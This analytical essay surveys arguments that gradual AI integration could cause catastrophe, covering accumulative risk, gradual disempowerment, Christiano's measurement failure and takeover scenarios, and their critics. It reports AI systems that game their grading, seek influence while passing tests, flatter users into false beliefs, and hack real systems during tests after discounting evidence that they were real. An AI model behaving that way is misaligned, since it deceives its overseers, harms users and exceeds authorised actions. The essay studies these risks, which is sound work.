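An estimate of 500 deaths a year from embedded AI depends on the assumption that each year's harm doesn't reduce society's ability to cope. People who think gradual integration could end in catastrophe reject that assumption. They think adding AI bit by bit to offices, markets and armies could change those institutions until they collapse together or stop serving people. They usually mean an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They disagree about how it would happen, and evidence for one route often doesn't support another.

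### Damage that builds up until something breaks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI build up and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

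Damage accumulates when it happens faster than people can repair it. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience out of 100, loses 5 a year to disruptions, and cannot recover if it falls below 35. If its courts, regulators and engineers can restore 6 points a year, it stays at 100, and a 40-point shock leaves it at 60. If they can restore only 4, it falls to 70 after 30 years, and the same shock takes it to 30, which is too low for it to recover.

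Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Five problems have been growing for years. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Constant surveillance has taught people to censor themselves and distrust their governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Finally, AI profiling has worn away basic rights. Then the collapse begins:

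1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot.
3. Years of disinformation have left the public divided and distrustful, so governments struggle to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors in the chaotic conditions.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

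Each step in the scenario is possible, but it supports the hypothesis less well than it might seem. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock should be enough once society is fragile, but the trigger here is a simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The last step, from widespread war to permanent collapse, is the least explained.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weak evidence that recovery is impossible, since the world economy was growing again within a year or so. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to build better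 monitoring, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone locates them, it will be hard to say what evidence would refute the hypothesis.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The second account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), describes a future in which the economy may be booming and crime falling, but people have lost their influence over both. This could happen without a collapse, and without any AI system malfunctioning or plotting against anyone.

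Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions can't run without people's work. They think the second reason matters more than most of us realise, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people's work.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't, and less money will reach workers. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling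 to afford necessities.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a destructive ideology going with few human believers.

The argument about the state is the most concrete. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that stops half of all work would cost it 40% of its income. If AI companies pay 90% of the taxes and workers only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%, and the government could ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens' consent. Norway is a partial counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But Norway still needed its people to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen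 if a state no longer needed its workers.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could protect people from economic decline, but in their view it would also make people depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. It would then be more important that governments stay honest, at a time when citizens had less power over them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both accounts under the heading "gradual loss of control". Both start slowly, but their remedies could conflict. A society might protect itself from collapse by letting AI run its power grids and markets more reliably, but then need its people even less.

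### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave an earlier account in a 2019 essay on what failure with AI would look like. He began by noting that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test which messages win a person's vote, but it can't test in the same way whether its candidate would help create the society that person wants. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so it advances measurable goals more than the ones people actually care about.

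For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. Christiano thought the systems would eventually become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and that reformers would face millions of programs pursuing simple targets. People might get richer throughout, and there might be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Of the three accounts, Christiano's is the closest to today's documented harms. Australia's cabinet budgeted for savings from Robodebt without checking that the debts were real, and UnitedHealthcare reportedly set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of a forecast. But people chose those targets, and other people later exposed the damage. Christiano's account requires that people lose the ability to expose such damage.

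The second half of Christiano's essay describes a less gradual failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and tests might not reveal them, because a system seeking influence has a good reason to score well. Such systems would behave usefully until a war, cyberattack or other crisis made many automated systems fail together, the most extreme form of correlated failure. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano said people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose it, and by then most of them would be AI. In a talk published as *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields.

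### What early evidence would look like

The three accounts imply different warning signs:

| Account | What should start to change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Institutions recover more slowly from each disruption | Recovery stays as fast, or gets faster, as AI spreads |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Less of national income goes to workers, and AI makes more major decisions | Workers keep their share even where AI can do their jobs |
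| Christiano | Measured results improve while the things people care about get worse | People keep finding and replacing bad measures in time |

Nobody has good data over time for the first or third. For the second, the payroll records discussed earlier show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but total employment in the sample still grew. The economy still depends on human workers, though on this account that dependence would hardly have begun to decline.

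The most detailed early evidence is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The scales measured whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over to Claude actions that ought to express the user's own values.

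Anthropic's summary of the study puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In some severe cases, Claude spent dozens of messages confirming a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it told users word for word what to write to a partner. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

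Sharma and colleagues call this "potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, or about 270, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users in the second group had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back to tell it.

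The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, but this may only mean that different people were leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is Christiano's problem on a small scale, because a thumbs-up is easier to measure than a person's long-term interests. Training a chatbot to win approval could therefore encourage disempowering answers. However, when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, selecting the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

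The ratings are rough. The team reports that over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and a rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe cases. The study also had no comparison with the friends, astrologers and internet forums that people might have consulted instead, although friends also write each other's break-up messages.

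The study's biggest limitation as evidence for the long-run claim is that it covers individuals chatting with AI, while the claim is about institutions. Sharma's team suggest a connection: people who work with AI may outcompete those who work alone, and if the AI's values shape their joint work, more and more of the economy's output will reflect values nobody chose. That is plausible, but they did not test it. One severe case in 1,300 conversations is very weak evidence about whether governments will stop needing their citizens.

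### Would people put up with it?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's papers, he finds only feedback that makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance, but the resistance never wins. He compares the people in them to static onlookers.

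Jedlička can point to many cases in which people did react. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals to organise more effectively than the Luddites did. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. Fear of advanced AI could also cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls the "social singularity".

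Jedlička is right that both papers pay too little attention to conflict, but he overstates how completely they ignore correction. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk has a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and say it might fail because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. They also propose ways to preserve human influence. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

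The welfare scandals support him up to a point. Victims, lawyers and journalists got the systems stopped, but it took almost two years in Michigan and more than four in Australia. In the Netherlands, it took about 14 years for the highest administrative court to abandon the all-or-nothing rule. Correction works if it happens before the next several systems are in place. In these cases, it also depended on victims who could sue and voters whom ministers feared, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those powers to weaken.

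Resistance might not improve the outcome. Jedlička imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and he accepts that a long, gradual decline could end in sudden revolution. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome.

### Is adoption slow enough to keep people in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more reassuring argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish four stages: inventing an AI method, building products with it, people deciding to adopt those products, and diffusion, in which organisations, laws and habits change. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and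 Kapoor expect people to remain mostly in control.

In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor name some of the obstacles: companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with the "AI 2027" scenario, in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that unrealistic because later inventions depend on what people learn from using earlier ones.

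Individuals have adopted AI very quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. But asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't hand over control of anything important. The October survey found that financial firms still give very few agents broad autonomy, so finance fits the theory well.

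AI does not always spread slowly into dangerous work. Choosing military targets is among its most dangerous uses, yet the American military reportedly used Claude to help do this in Iran less than three years after Anthropic first released the model. People formally stayed in control, but that means little if they approve targets without checking them.

Slow adoption is also a better argument against predictions of sudden upheaval than against the long-run claim, whose defenders already assume gradual change. Decades would be long enough for everything Kulveit and colleagues describe. Slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct problems, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that noticing them is hard. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their explanation of the essay, says the popularity of AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while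 the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened.

The pace could also change. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but points out that AI still differs from earlier technologies such as electricity, which never helped to design the next version of itself. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. This could shorten the invention stage, though offices would still have to reorganise their work around what the laboratories produced.

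### The case for worrying about a sudden takeover first

Some researchers make the opposite criticism, that people could lose control of AI long before a gradual decline had time to matter. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In discussions of his 2019 essay, he had thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

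His reason is closely related to the one he gave in 2019. In training, models earn rewards for high scores rather than for helping people, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading. The gap between what people measure and what they want would then lead to disaster inside a few AI companies, without decades of drift in the wider economy.

Several incidents in 2026 made loss of control seem less hypothetical. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company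 during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar cases.

These incidents are good evidence that capable models can do real damage when their developers misjudge a test, but much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. The models were carrying out hacking tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A takeover would require models to pursue power against their developers' wishes and to keep it once people noticed.

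If Christiano's three-year estimate is roughly right, preventing a takeover is more urgent than preserving workers' bargaining power in 2045. But some precautions would help with both. A rogue system could do more harm and would be harder to switch off in a society that had already let AI run its banks, power grids and police. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and separate bodies that watch for growing damage in each sector.

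Autonomous weapons could contribute to either a gradual or a sudden catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues count soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders among the last checks on a government, and autonomous weapons would remove that check. A reader of Christiano's 2019 essay complained that people were overlooking the robot armies in its scenario, and Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the second half. Anyone who believes that gradual integration could end in catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to oppose autonomous weapons, even if those weapons have so far killed very few people.
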